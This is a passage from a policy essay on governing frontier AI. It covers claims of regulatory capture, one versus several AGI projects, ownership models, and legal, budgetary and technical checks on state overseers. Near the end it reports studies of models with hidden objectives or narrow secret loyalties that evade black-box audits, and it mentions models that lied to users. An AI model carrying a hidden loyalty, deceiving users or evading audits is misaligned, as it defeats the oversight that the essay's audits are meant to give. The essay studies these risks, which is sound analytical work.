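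Amodei replied to Sacks that Anthropic had supported a California law, SB 53, which spares companies with annual revenue below $500 million. The law's main duties apply only to developers above that threshold that have also trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and can face fines of up to $1 million per violation, but they do not need permission to release a model. Developers with less revenue that train such large models have lighter duties, and most start-ups have none. This is a good answer to the charge that the law crushes small companies, because Anthropic and its largest rivals bear nearly all the cost.

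The effect on smaller companies depends on the threshold. One based only on computing power will catch more of them over time. Suppose that training with 10^26 operations costs $100 million today and that the cost halves every two years. In four years it would cost $25 million, which many start-ups could raise. A revenue threshold avoids this problem, but it can exempt a small company with a dangerous model. Both kinds also add costs just as a growing company begins to challenge the leaders. Still, a company can plan for a published threshold, but not for the NSA's classified one.

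The leading developers have mostly disagreed with one another, whereas we would expect them to lobby together for approval rules if they had wanted those rules as a barrier to entry. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed an earlier California safety bill, SB 1047, while Anthropic gave it qualified support after amendments. By May 2025 Altman had changed his mind about licensing and told the Senate that requiring government approval for releases would be "disastrous". The developers' campaign money is also divided. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped to fund a political group with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

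Federal disclosures show that in 2024 OpenAI spent $1.76 million on lobbying and Anthropic $720,000, while Meta, which was then publishing its models' weights, spent about $24 million. The disclosures list the subjects companies lobbied on but not what they asked for, and Meta also lobbies on many matters besides AI, so the totals cannot establish whether established firms wanted a barrier to entry. The attempt to cut the government's review from 90 days to 14 is more informative, because established firms that wanted such a barrier would have had less reason to shorten the review.

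Anthropic fits Sacks's description best, because it has consistently asked for regulation and can afford to comply. But the laws it has supported spare most of its smaller competitors, and Amodei's latest proposals would slow its own models. His charge is more convincing when companies help to write technical standards. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic began drafting a jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and it hopes the work will become the basis for industry-wide rules. These companies know the subject well, and Anthropic has invited others to join. One proposed measure is how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools allow, which would usually count more heavily against the most advanced model than against a less advanced one.

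Secret approvals put established firms in a different position from the airlines Stigler described, which benefited from a regulator that kept newcomers out. Anthropic and OpenAI already had the leading models in June, but they still had to wait for officials who could hold back their products without publishing a reason. A company that depends on such approvals has a strong incentive to stay on good terms with whoever is in office, even if it never asked for the rules.

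## One state project, several companies or an international body

When the US government uses contracts, export letters and release reviews, companies still own the models. The government could instead change who owns them, either by merging the leading developers into a single state-directed effort, called a centralised project, or by sharing ownership with other countries.

### Forethought's analysis

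Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares one project with several. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who wrote the paper, also worked on *AI-Enabled Coups*, so they were already worried about small groups seizing power. They use "Western" to mean mostly American.

A single project would have no American rival to race against. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that this would help as much as it seems to, because teams inside one project can race each other, and if there were several companies, regulation could slow them down. Competition can also improve safety. Companies look for faults in each other's models, publish safety research to appear responsible, and try to win customers who want reliable products.

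The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A country with a long lead has time to stop and test a dangerous model, and pooling American computing power might lengthen the lead. But China might respond by pooling its own, perhaps more efficiently. A single American project would probably be more bureaucratic and try fewer ideas. It might also provoke China into blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. And if politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to pause it at the crucial moment.

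Security has a similar trade-off. One project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. It would also be a more tempting target, and if it grew larger than the companies it replaced combined, spies would have more employees and buildings to target. Forethought therefore expects centralisation to protect better against ordinary thieves than against China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have a stronger motive to do so.

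A single state project would concentrate power more clearly than several companies would. Without competitors, fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing or find a secret loyalty in a model. The project would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker ones. It would also work more closely with the White House, because a president has time to deal closely with one project but not with six. The government could let many companies adapt and sell the project's models, but it could also reverse that policy. A monopoly would lose much less by withholding its best model than a company with competitors would.

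Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that centralising is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, but they stress that they are very uncertain. They say they could be wrong if, for example, it is impossible to secure several companies, or regulation fails to slow the race between them. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, which is lower than many people's estimates. A reader who thinks this danger is much greater could accept most of their analysis and still prefer one project. They also think that how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects.

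They reject the argument that centralisation is inevitable. If it were, comparing the options would be pointless. High training costs favour fewer developers, but not necessarily one. If training cost each developer $100 billion and the resulting models earned $250 billion in total, two companies could split the revenue and both make a profit. A government can also buy AI for defence, as the Pentagon does, without the kind of project that Aschenbrenner forecast.

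### Readers' objections

Even *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay on the dangers of a single project, accepts that decentralised development may make it harder to maintain high safety standards. A reader developed this point in the online discussion of Forethought's analysis, *Should there be just one western AGI project*, by comparing building AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are safe systems and others are dangerous ones. Each extra project adds another draw, even if nobody is racing. If attacking humanity is easier than defending it, one dangerous system could cause a catastrophe despite several safe ones. If each draw has a 5 per cent chance of producing a dangerous system, four independent draws have about an 18.5 per cent chance of producing at least one.

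A co-author replied that a single good project might save the rest by finding and sharing a reliable way to make AI safe, or by producing convincing evidence that ordinary training leads to systems that seek power. The critic doubted that companies would give such valuable methods to competitors. The number of draws also depends on how many models developers train, and one large project might train many. Companies that use similar methods may share the same faults, in which case the draws are not independent.

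The author later became somewhat more worried about racing. Companies had released models that lied to users, and customers had kept using them because the models were more capable. The author still thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

The critic made a similar argument about theft. Suppose hackers have a 50 per cent chance of stealing the model from a single project. If they divide their efforts among three companies, their chance of stealing it from each might fall to 33 per cent, but their chance of succeeding at least once would be 1 − 0.67³, or about 70 per cent. Forethought replies that the government could protect several companies or require them to meet a high standard. That would lower all these figures, but each of the three companies would still need better security than a single project to give the same overall protection.

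Other readers questioned the comparison itself. One wanted to compare projects at the same level of capability, since a centralised project might reach a dangerous level sooner. Another pointed out that a monopoly might have a strong reason to sell its best model, because it could charge very high prices. That weakens the claim that a single project would not release its models, though few people could afford them. A third feared that the president would appoint a leader who did not take the dangers seriously. This is a strong practical objection to centralising soon, because there would be no better-run competitor to make up for a bad appointment.

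### When rivals make a seizure of power less likely

A toy calculation with illustrative numbers shows how rivals can reduce the risk that someone uses AI to seize power. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the leaders of a single project attempt to seize power, and nothing would stop them. The risk of a successful seizure is then 5 per cent.

Suppose there are four independent projects, each with only a 3 per cent chance of making an attempt, perhaps because its leaders fear the others. The chance that none tries is 0.97⁴, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11.5 per cent, which is more than twice the chance with one project.

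If rivals stop 70 per cent of attempts, the chance of a successful seizure falls from 11.5 per cent to about 3.4 per cent. Four projects are safer than one only if rivals stop more than about 56 per cent of attempts. That threshold would be about 15 per cent with two projects and 70 per cent with six, if each project still had a 3 per cent chance of trying.

| Illustrative case | At least one attempt | Successful seizure |
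|---|---|---|
| One project, nothing stops it | 5% | 5% |
| Four independent projects, rivals stop 70% of attempts | 11.5% | 3.4% |
| Four projects, rivals stop only 40% | 11.5% | 6.9% |
| Four projects that all try together or not at all, and nobody stops them | 3% | 3% |
| Four projects, rivals stop 70%, plus a 2% chance that a government patron uses all four | 13.2% | 5.4% |

Correlated motives can raise or lower the risk. If the same crisis tempted all four projects at once, there would be fewer separate occasions for an attempt, but no uninvolved rival would be left to stop it. In the table's extreme case, the risk is 3 per cent. A weaker connection could be worse, because company heads with the same investors and political friends might make separate attempts but be reluctant to stop each other. If that reduced the stopping rate to 40 per cent, four projects would be more dangerous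 than one.

A shared government patron is a bigger problem, because the same president could pressure all four companies through contracts and release approvals. In the table, a 2 per cent chance that the president successfully uses all four companies is enough to cancel the advantage of having rivals, and even 1.6 per cent would be enough. Rivals can also make it easier for a government to get round a company that refuses. When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic in February 2026, OpenAI announced its own deal within hours.

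The calculation also leaves out the harm from failed attempts. With four independent projects and a 70 per cent stopping rate, there is about an 8 per cent chance that someone makes an attempt and rivals defeat it, and a failed coup can still kill many people. The stopping rate depends on how close the rivals are, because a company two years behind the leader may be unable to stop it.

### Who would own, vote and be able to seize the assets

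Two proposals would spread ownership beyond one government while keeping a dominant American role. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) favours companies whose shares people around the world can buy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. The table compares these with the other main arrangements.

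| Arrangement | Who owns it | Who votes | Who can seize it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single US project | The US government | Nobody outside the government | The government already has it | A president uses it against opponents |
| Several companies | Their shareholders | Founders and large investors | The host government | Owners escape control, or racing weakens safety |
| Open global investment | Investors around the world | Shareholders, with more votes for some shares | The host government, except for assets abroad | The host breaks its promises, or the company becomes too powerful to regulate |
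| Allied partnership | Governments and companies that invest | Mainly the US government | The US government | Allies pay but lose access |
| CERN model | Member states | Member states, equally | The host country, in breach of a treaty | Spies steal the models, or members build their own |
| Intelsat model | Member states, by investment | Member states, mostly by investment | The host country, in breach of a treaty | The largest investor dominates, or others leave |
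| Open release | Nobody has exclusive control of the copies | Nobody | Nobody can recall every copy | Criminals or hostile armies misuse the model |

### Open global investment

In one version of Bostrom's model, a single American company, which he calls AGI Corp, sells shares to people, pension funds and governments everywhere. Even a rival such as China could invest, perhaps up to a limit of 20 per cent per country. The US government could still regulate the company or stop a dangerous model, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. Bostrom also allows for several such companies and does not say which version is better.

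He argues that this would be fairer to the rest of the world than an American state project, which would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's people. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for world share ownership. For an American state project it would be 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake. The difference is small, and both distributions are extremely unequal. Someone with no savings would also have no vote in the company, while a poor American can at least vote for the government that runs a state project.

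Shareholders might also have very little control, so millions of people could share the profits without being able to dismiss the management. Bostrom's example has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, and founders could receive the class with the most votes. If founders held 1 per cent of the shares, all with 1,000 votes, and everyone else held shares with one vote, the founders would have about 91 per cent of the votes.

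Bostrom suggests keeping some data centres and model weights abroad to discourage the US government from seizing the company. Another option is to give several countries cryptographic keys to send regular messages to the data centres. If too few messages arrived, the computers would stop. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six could shut down the company by withholding theirs. The US government would probably refuse to let foreign governments switch off computers that its own economy and armed forces relied on.

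His main protection against confiscation is political. Powerful shareholders at home and abroad would lose money if a government confiscated the company, so they would oppose the seizure. But they may also oppose a safety rule that reduces the company's profits. A company with enough powerful shareholders to resist seizure may be able to resist oversight too, which would entrench its owners.

Bostrom also expects AI to develop too quickly for ordinary regulation. He suggests regular meetings with a government task force, officials working inside the company, or even a formal public-private partnership. These arrangements could speed up oversight, but they would also make the company less independent of the government, and that independence is a large part of his case against a state project.

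Anthropic's IPO in November 2026 brought the industry a little closer to his model. But the model depends on American promises, and the June export order against Anthropic gives foreign investors good reason to question what a share in an American AI company would be worth in a crisis.

### An allied partnership

Belfield takes the F-35 fighter as his example. Lockheed Martin leads that programme for the United States, and allied countries share the costs in return for different levels of access. His AI partnership would begin with a pilot project and build a larger computing cluster for each new generation of models. If the partnership worked, chipmakers would sell it their best chips first, and perhaps eventually sell them to no one else. Private developers would then have to join it or build smaller models.

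He ranks this partnership against private projects and a purely national one on seven criteria. He puts it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostile races and preventing misuse. He ranks a national project first for security and private projects first for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, but he gives plausible reasons for them. A government that has to persuade allies and investors to pay for a training run will find it harder to keep the run secret. Rival countries may also be less afraid of a surprise attack if several governments would have to know about it in advance.

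The allies' power would be limited, though. The computers would be in the United States, where American agencies would protect them, and Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions. Allies would have no formal votes, but they could object or leave. The threat to leave would be strong at first, because the project would need Taiwanese chips and Dutch chipmaking machines. It would be much weaker once the allies had delivered them.

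The Manhattan Project is a warning to countries considering a joint AI project. Britain and Canada gave the Manhattan Project scientists and research, but Belfield notes that they had no say in its decisions and no access to the bomb after the war. East Asian allies that rely on American protection would find it especially hard to leave a joint AI project. The partners could each hold a copy of the model weights, which would make it harder to shut any of them out but would also make the weights easier to steal.

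Even strong allies might do little to prevent entrenchment in the United States. They would have an obvious reason to object if a president planned to use the system against them, but less reason to risk their own access to it by objecting to its use against American journalists or opposition politicians, which they might never learn about.

### The CERN and Intelsat models

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a popular model for an international AI project. Its member states fund it jointly and each have one vote on its council. No single government could use a similar AI project against its opponents without the others' consent, as long as the project kept control of its models' weights.

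An international AI project modelled on CERN would be difficult. Physicists can share their results because particle physics has little direct military use, whereas a stolen AI model might be a weapon. Bostrom points out that staff from many countries, some perhaps with diplomatic protection, would be hard to screen for spies. Belfield thinks a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable, so he prefers an alliance. Even CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine.

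An international project would not stop countries from building their own models. A treaty would have to ban these models, and governments would have to trust each other to obey it. The Baruch Plan had the same problem. Voters would also have little control over the project. They can vote out their own government but not an international director, and their government would have only one vote among many.

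Intelsat, which governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites, was closer to a business, and its members earned a return on their money. It had its headquarters in Washington, and the United States began with about 61 per cent of the investment. Members' votes depended largely on how much they invested and used the system, while a separate assembly gave each country one vote. Some decisions needed more than a simple majority. Countries other than the United States gained more influence over time, and governments privatised the organisation in 2001.

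Intelsat is encouraging evidence that a leading country will share control if it begins with most of the power and others can expect a profit. A foreign government might also prefer this model to owning shares in an American company, because the United States would normally tax the company's profits. But the Soviet Union created a rival network, Intersputnik, and several other countries launched their own satellites. Intelsat also had years to reduce American control. If AI developed as quickly as Bostrom thinks it might, a project could gain decisive power while its largest investor still controlled it.

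### Control by companies

Companies are also weakly accountable. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta although he owns far less than half its shares, so the other shareholders cannot remove him. Alphabet, Google's parent company, also gives its founders extra votes. Some developers are public benefit corporations, which lets their directors put a public mission ahead of profit. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that mission.

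OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within five days after almost all the employees threatened to leave. The employees had more power than the board in this case, and they could also use it against a chief executive who tried to abuse the company's models. Their threats to leave would matter much less if AI did most of the research.

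A company that controlled the most capable AI could entrench its owners' power and make them very hard to restrain, even if they never held public office. It could keep its best model for its own use, buy competitors, or sell the government models that were secretly loyal to the company. It could also spend its profits on elections and lobbying, so that politicians came to depend on the people they were supposed to regulate.

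The companies are also less independent of each other than they look. Belfield reported in 2024 that only four or five technology giants and their partners could afford to work at the frontier. They buy chips from many of the same suppliers and often have the same investors. Bostrom cites an estimate that three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about 25 per cent of the votes in the largest American public companies. These investors have shown no interest in a coup, but they have little reason to want the companies they own to fight each other.

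Company control still has an important advantage over state control because a government can break up a company, while companies have no such power over a government. This advantage lasts only while the government is willing and able to act. If officials relied on a company's models for defence and tax collection, they might be unable to punish the company without disabling those functions.

### Open release

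Publishing a model's weights would weaken the control that both governments and companies have over who can use it. A small country could run the model without American permission, and an opposition party could keep using it after a hostile government came to power. Researchers could examine the weights for hidden dispositions without asking the developer for access.

The same features make misuse hard to stop, because the developer cannot cut off a criminal who has removed the safeguards. Open models are still worse at cyberattacks than the best closed ones, but a model that is fairly harmless at release could become more dangerous as people find better ways to use it. If defence is much harder than attack, as the reader who raised the urn analogy believed, giving everyone the same model would not make everyone equally safe.

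Open release also does not decide who trains the next model. A company or government still has to pay for an enormous computing cluster, and it can stop publishing its models whenever it gains a decisive lead. A country that relied on free models could then fall a generation behind when access matters most.

Forethought suggests a compromise in which the leading developer must sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. Effective computing power counts improvements in algorithms as well as chips. If effective computing power grew tenfold each year, rivals would be about a year behind. The rule would limit the leader's advantage without making the weights public, though each buyer would be another target for thieves. It would also need an enforcer that the leading developer could not intimidate. If the leader were a state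 project, the enforcer would have to be independent of the government that owned it.

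## Ways to constrain the state as overseer

Officials will have some power over frontier AI whether companies, one government or several own it. Most proposed limits on that power are older than AI, so they have a track record in other fields. A few are technical, and governments have little or no experience with them.

### Who decides, and on what grounds

An agency responsible for promoting an industry has a reason to overlook its dangers, as the Atomic Energy Commission did before Congress divided it in 1974. Giving promotion and regulation to separate agencies removes that reason. Congress has to make the division by statute, because a president can reverse one made by executive order. Even then, the regulator may depend on the industry's expertise. In 1996 Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration to put safety first and stop promoting air travel. The agency still let Boeing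 employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. One crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total.

The NSA's conflict of interest may be more dangerous with AI, because the agency decides which models need a review and may also want to use them. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends making the government's testing centre, CAISI, the lead evaluator instead. The Commerce Department's export control bureau could then restrict a model only if CAISI had issued a written finding of danger. This would make it harder for one official to act on a rumour or a grudge. But CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, so a determined commerce secretary could pressure both offices.

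The government could divide control of its own copies of models in a similar way. Several bodies would have to agree before anyone retrained a model or removed its restrictions, which would stop a president from quietly turning a defensive system against opponents. The nuclear precedent is discouraging, because presidents after Truman moved nuclear weapons from civilian to military custody, partly to let the armed forces respond faster. There will be the same pressure to undo any division of control over AI that slows the response to an attack.

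Published criteria and written reasons make favouritism and retaliation harder, because an official has to explain why one company's model is more dangerous than another's. Judges can then compare the explanation with the evidence. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because it appeared contrived, and the government dropped the question. This safeguard fails if the criteria are so vague that almost any reason will satisfy them. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticises the June order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking.

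### Courts, budgets and expiry dates

A court can overturn an unlawful order, but a company may lose its customers while it waits. American courts can act quickly. In 1971 a judge temporarily stopped the New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper 15 days later. Anthropic won temporary relief from the Pentagon's measures within about three weeks of suing, but the final ruling in California took more than five months. A quick ruling achieves little if judges accept whatever the government says about national security, as the later ruling in Washington shows. A statute could help by setting a deadline for a hearing and letting judges examine classified evidence.

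Congress can refuse to pay for a programme or attach conditions to the money. In 2003 it cut off funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search huge amounts of personal data for signs of terrorism. That ended the project, but journalists later found some of the research had continued at intelligence agencies. Secret budgets therefore weaken this check, and so do large sums that Congress approves only once. The administration's 2027 defence request includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. It is part of a $350 billion package that the Senate could pass by a simple majority, outside the annual budget. Senate appropriators want to move almost $69 billion of the administration's requests back into the regular process, where Congress would have to approve the spending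 each year.

Sunset clauses, which make a power expire unless the legislature renews it, are meant to counter the ratchet that Higgs described. They work best when renewal requires a vote that might fail. Congress let the law behind the NSA's telephone records programme lapse in 2020, and Section 702 lapsed in June 2026. But a president can renew a national emergency without asking Congress, and the one President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force in 2025.

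A sunset clause can also remove protections. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a bill whose transparency and auditing duties for AI companies would expire after three years. A Congress worried about official power would instead make the reporting duties permanent and set an expiry date on the government's authority to restrict models.

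### Inspectors general, whistleblowers and testers

Inspectors general investigate their own agencies and can uncover misuse that outsiders would not see. In 2007, a review ordered by Congress and carried out by the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had broken the rules for national security letters, which demand private records without a judge's approval. But inspectors general depend for their jobs on the president, whom their findings may embarrass. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. That September, a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

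Whistleblowers can report abuses even where inspectors are weak or absent, if the law protects their jobs and gives them someone independent to tell. In 2019, the Trump administration initially withheld from Congress an intelligence officer's complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine, but the complaint eventually reached Congress and led to his impeachment. The following year, Trump dismissed the inspector general who had forwarded it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests letting staff of a government AI project raise objections through a representative who keeps them anonymous, and protecting disclosures that staff reasonably believe would make a catastrophe less likely. Most current proposals for AI whistleblowers cover company employees, but a government analyst who saw a model used against journalists would need protection at least as much.

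To stop agencies from using testers' access for their own operations, a statute could let testers examine a model on the developer's premises, forbid them to keep the weights or pass on access, and require them to report software flaws to the people who can fix them. Cato Institute (2026) cites American laws on census and statistical data as examples of limits on the government's use of its own data. Under one such law, an official who deliberately discloses confidential statistical data can go to prison for up to five years.

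The US census shows that legal limits on how the state uses information can work, but also that lawmakers can remove them. Officials have mostly kept census answers confidential for decades. But Congress suspended the protection during the Second World War, and in 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. If Congress changed the law on AI inspections, inspectors who had never held a copy of a model's weights would have much less to hand over.

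### Limits in public contracts

A supplier's terms can forbid the government to use its model for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. This can block a misuse before Congress has considered it, but only if the supplier notices the breach and is willing to lose the customer. Anthropic's limits ended up only giving the Pentagon a reason to exclude the company. In *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, Gantt (2026) calls such terms "reverse regulation", in which private firms set the rules for public institutions. He considers them undemocratic and brittle, and fears they will replace proper legislation.

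He is right that a statute would be better, since it would bind every supplier and survive a change of contractor. But the public also learned from the contract dispute which uses the law doesn't prohibit. According to Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI, so at least two large suppliers might welcome rules that ended competition to accept the fewest limits.

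### AI that follows the law

O'Keefe and co-authors (2025) propose that advanced AI agents should have to obey the law and refuse illegal instructions, even from the people they work for. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that they base this on the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. A human agent must obey the law, so an employer cannot escape it by giving an unlawful job to an employee. An AI system with the same duty could refuse an illegal order in place of the officials who might have refused it.

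Procurement rules could impose the duty by letting agencies buy only models that pass tests of legal compliance. Someone outside the agency would have to run those tests and check that nobody had retrained the model afterwards. No government appears to have used such a system for long enough to show whether it works.

Difficult cases would be common. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some acts are harmless when a person does them but dangerous at the speed and scale of AI. For example, a police officer may lawfully watch one street. A system that watched every street and remembered everyone would be very different, but the law may not yet forbid it. Many crimes also depend on intent, which is hard to apply to a machine.

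LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* also concedes that the law always has gaps, that clever AI systems will be good at finding them, and that using a gap is legal by definition. Its title refers to the Senate's constitutional role in approving treaties and appointments. If legislators had to approve major deployments in advance, they could refuse a lawful but dangerous one. They would be a weak check, however, if the same party controlled the Senate and the presidency.

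### Audits for secret loyalties

A law-following model is of little use if it also has a secret loyalty. Auditors can look for one by questioning the model (a black-box audit) or by examining its weights and training data.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) studied models that give unsafe help to a chosen person only under particular conditions. One audit technique started the model's answer with a phrase claiming a secret loyalty and let the model finish the sentence. Another asked the model to write the human's side of the conversation, to see whether that revealed anything. Narrow loyalties could escape such audits. Suspicious answers were also weak evidence of a secret loyalty, since under extreme prompts the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers 70 per cent of the time even without the loyalty training.

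An auditor who only questions a model can easily miss a hidden loyalty. If the loyalty activates on one in a million of the prompts the auditor might try, 10,000 random prompts have about a 1 per cent chance of triggering it, and even a million have only a 63 per cent chance. The chance could be far lower if the trigger is a secret password.

Deeper access to a model helps auditors find hidden aims. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. But the study used only one model, and the teams knew they were looking for something.

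Current audits can therefore find some hidden loyalties and show that a model behaved well on the cases tested, but they cannot prove that it has no hidden loyalties. An audit also covers only one version of a model, so the government could pass it and then retrain the model. Auditors would need to record a digital fingerprint of the approved weights and check later that the government was still using the same weights.

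### Logs and safety features for a centralised project

A log of official use records who asked a model to do what, and when. It would help expose an agency that received a model for defence and used it to watch opponents. The best precedent is the FBI's record of searches under Section 702, which government lawyers used to find improper searches. The later dispute over filters shows how such a record can fail, because analysts may have used filters to reach people's messages without this being logged as a search.

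Each entry in the log could include a short code calculated from the entry before it, so that anyone holding an earlier copy of the log could detect a deletion. A court or legislative office would need to hold that copy. The log would not record anything the agency did with a second copy of the model on another computer, and it would be a valuable target for spies.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features in case the US government puts AGI development into a single project:

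- staff would report dangerous capabilities quickly to the project's leaders
- both technical staff and leaders could pause the work in an emergency
- a board of experts would approve or block major decisions
- internal auditors and a separate team would monitor the risks
- a geopolitics division would plan for crises, including an attempt by insiders to seize power
- a research group would develop ways to verify international agreements
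- the board would set limits on the use of AI to automate the project's own research.

The first feature has the most detailed design. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever effective computing power grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability on an agreed list. The reporting threshold would be well below the level that required a pause. Hastings-Woodhouse models the urgent warnings on CRITIC, an American system for sending urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

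Most of these features would do more to protect the project's leaders from accidents than to protect the public from abuse by those leaders. A fast warning system, for example, is no help if the person receiving the warning is the one misusing the model. The board is the main exception, because Congress would give it legal authority to refuse permission for training a new model or giving a system more access. It would be a real check only if the president could not choose and dismiss its members at will. The proposals draw on interviews with experts, and no government has tested them together.

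### The June directive under a different procedure

The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is a useful test of several of these limits. The Commerce Department restricted both models for 18 days after it learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards. According to the Atlantic Council, a White House official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". The Council's essay proposes requiring a written finding of broad, continuing harm before such an order. Four congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified a renewal.

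Suppose Congress had also set a public threshold, and a company could get a court hearing within a week. The threshold could be like the one in the draft bill that Broadband Breakfast describes, which is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage.

| | What happened in June | What the process would have required |
|---|---|---|
| Before the order | Officials learned of Amazon's technique and spoke to Anthropic | CAISI tests the technique and writes a finding against the public threshold |
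| 12 June | The order takes effect after about 90 minutes | The order can begin only once the finding is ready |
| Within 48 hours of the finding | No required report to Congress | Committees receive the finding |
| Within a week of the order | Private negotiations | A judge hears Anthropic's objections |
| Lifting the order | Anthropic makes promises whose exact terms are private | Officials publish the terms, or the order expires after 30 days |

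The written finding would probably have made the largest difference. Anthropic later found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and CAISI could have checked this before anyone acted. CAISI might have concluded that Fable 5 added too little danger to meet the threshold, or asked for a narrower measure against the reported technique. The 30-day limit would have changed nothing, because the government lifted the controls after 18 days.

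The finding would also have taken time. If CAISI had needed two days, attackers would have had Fable 5 for five, because it had already been public for three. If the danger had been real, they could have used those two extra days to find flaws in hospitals or power companies, and a later order could not have taken that knowledge away.

To compare the costs, suppose a needless shutdown costs Anthropic and its customers $20 million a day, leaving a dangerous model available costs the public $500 million a day, and two days of testing correctly shows whether the model is dangerous.

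| Procedure | Cost if the alarm is false | Cost after 12 June if the danger is real |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate order lasting 18 days | $360 million | None |
| Finding first, then an order | None | $1 billion |
| Immediate order that lapses after two days without a finding | $40 million | None |

With these numbers, waiting for the finding is best only if the chance of a real danger is below about 4 per cent. Above that, the immediate two-day order is better. The two-day order is always better than the 18-day order because it protects the public equally well and does much less harm if the alarm is false. A short emergency period therefore improves on a strict rule that the finding must come first.

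This result depends on CAISI finishing the tests. The Atlantic Council says the centre has too little money and no confirmed director. If CAISI missed the deadline, a dangerous model would become available to the public again. Officials could also abuse short orders by issuing a new one every two days, so the law would have to forbid a second order based on the same evidence.

### Cato's argument and the cost of procedure

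The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has published much of the recent argument for limiting the government's power over AI companies. *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (Frazier, 2026), published the day after the order against Anthropic took effect, treated the order as a question of arbitrary power. In July, *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) argued that informal vetting might be worse than a formal regulator like the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. Londoño also dislikes the formal model because he expects regulatory capture and political punishment. But a formal regulator has to give technical reasons, hear objections and stay within powers Congress defined. Anthropic instead had to negotiate in private, and the public learned about the jailbreak from the press.

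*We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londoño, 2026), his October essay, extends the argument to free speech. He says that officials' power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk, and he considers limits on government as urgent as limits on companies. The Pentagon dispute supports him, since a court found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. But his case is strongest against officials who use their discretion in secret, and much weaker against a regulator that publishes its reasons and answers to a court.

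One objection is that procedural requirements can keep an overseer from acting. The Environmental Protection Agency spent about ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, which causes cancer. A federal court overturned most of the ban in 1991, partly because the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail. Congress did not rewrite the law until 2016. A frontier developer could release dozens of models during one such case. Companies can also afford to challenge every step, so they can use appeals to delay regulation.

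Some procedure is unavoidable because an overseer's rules can be challenged in court. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how the First Amendment and administrative law could make a licensing system for AI models vulnerable to such challenges. It concludes that free speech protections do not rule out regulation, but that the people designing it have to plan for lawsuits. A statute that clearly defines an overseer's authority would therefore help the overseer as well as restrain it.

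Too much procedure could also push officials back toward secret pressure. Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that the government will not tolerate bad actors having easy access to highly capable models. If he is right, officials who cannot use the formal process in an emergency will turn to export rules or contracts instead. The best compromise is probably to let the overseer act quickly at first and require more evidence the longer an order lasts. The Center for American Progress has a similar proposal, which would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and a way for Congress to override the decision.

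### Bills in Congress after the November elections

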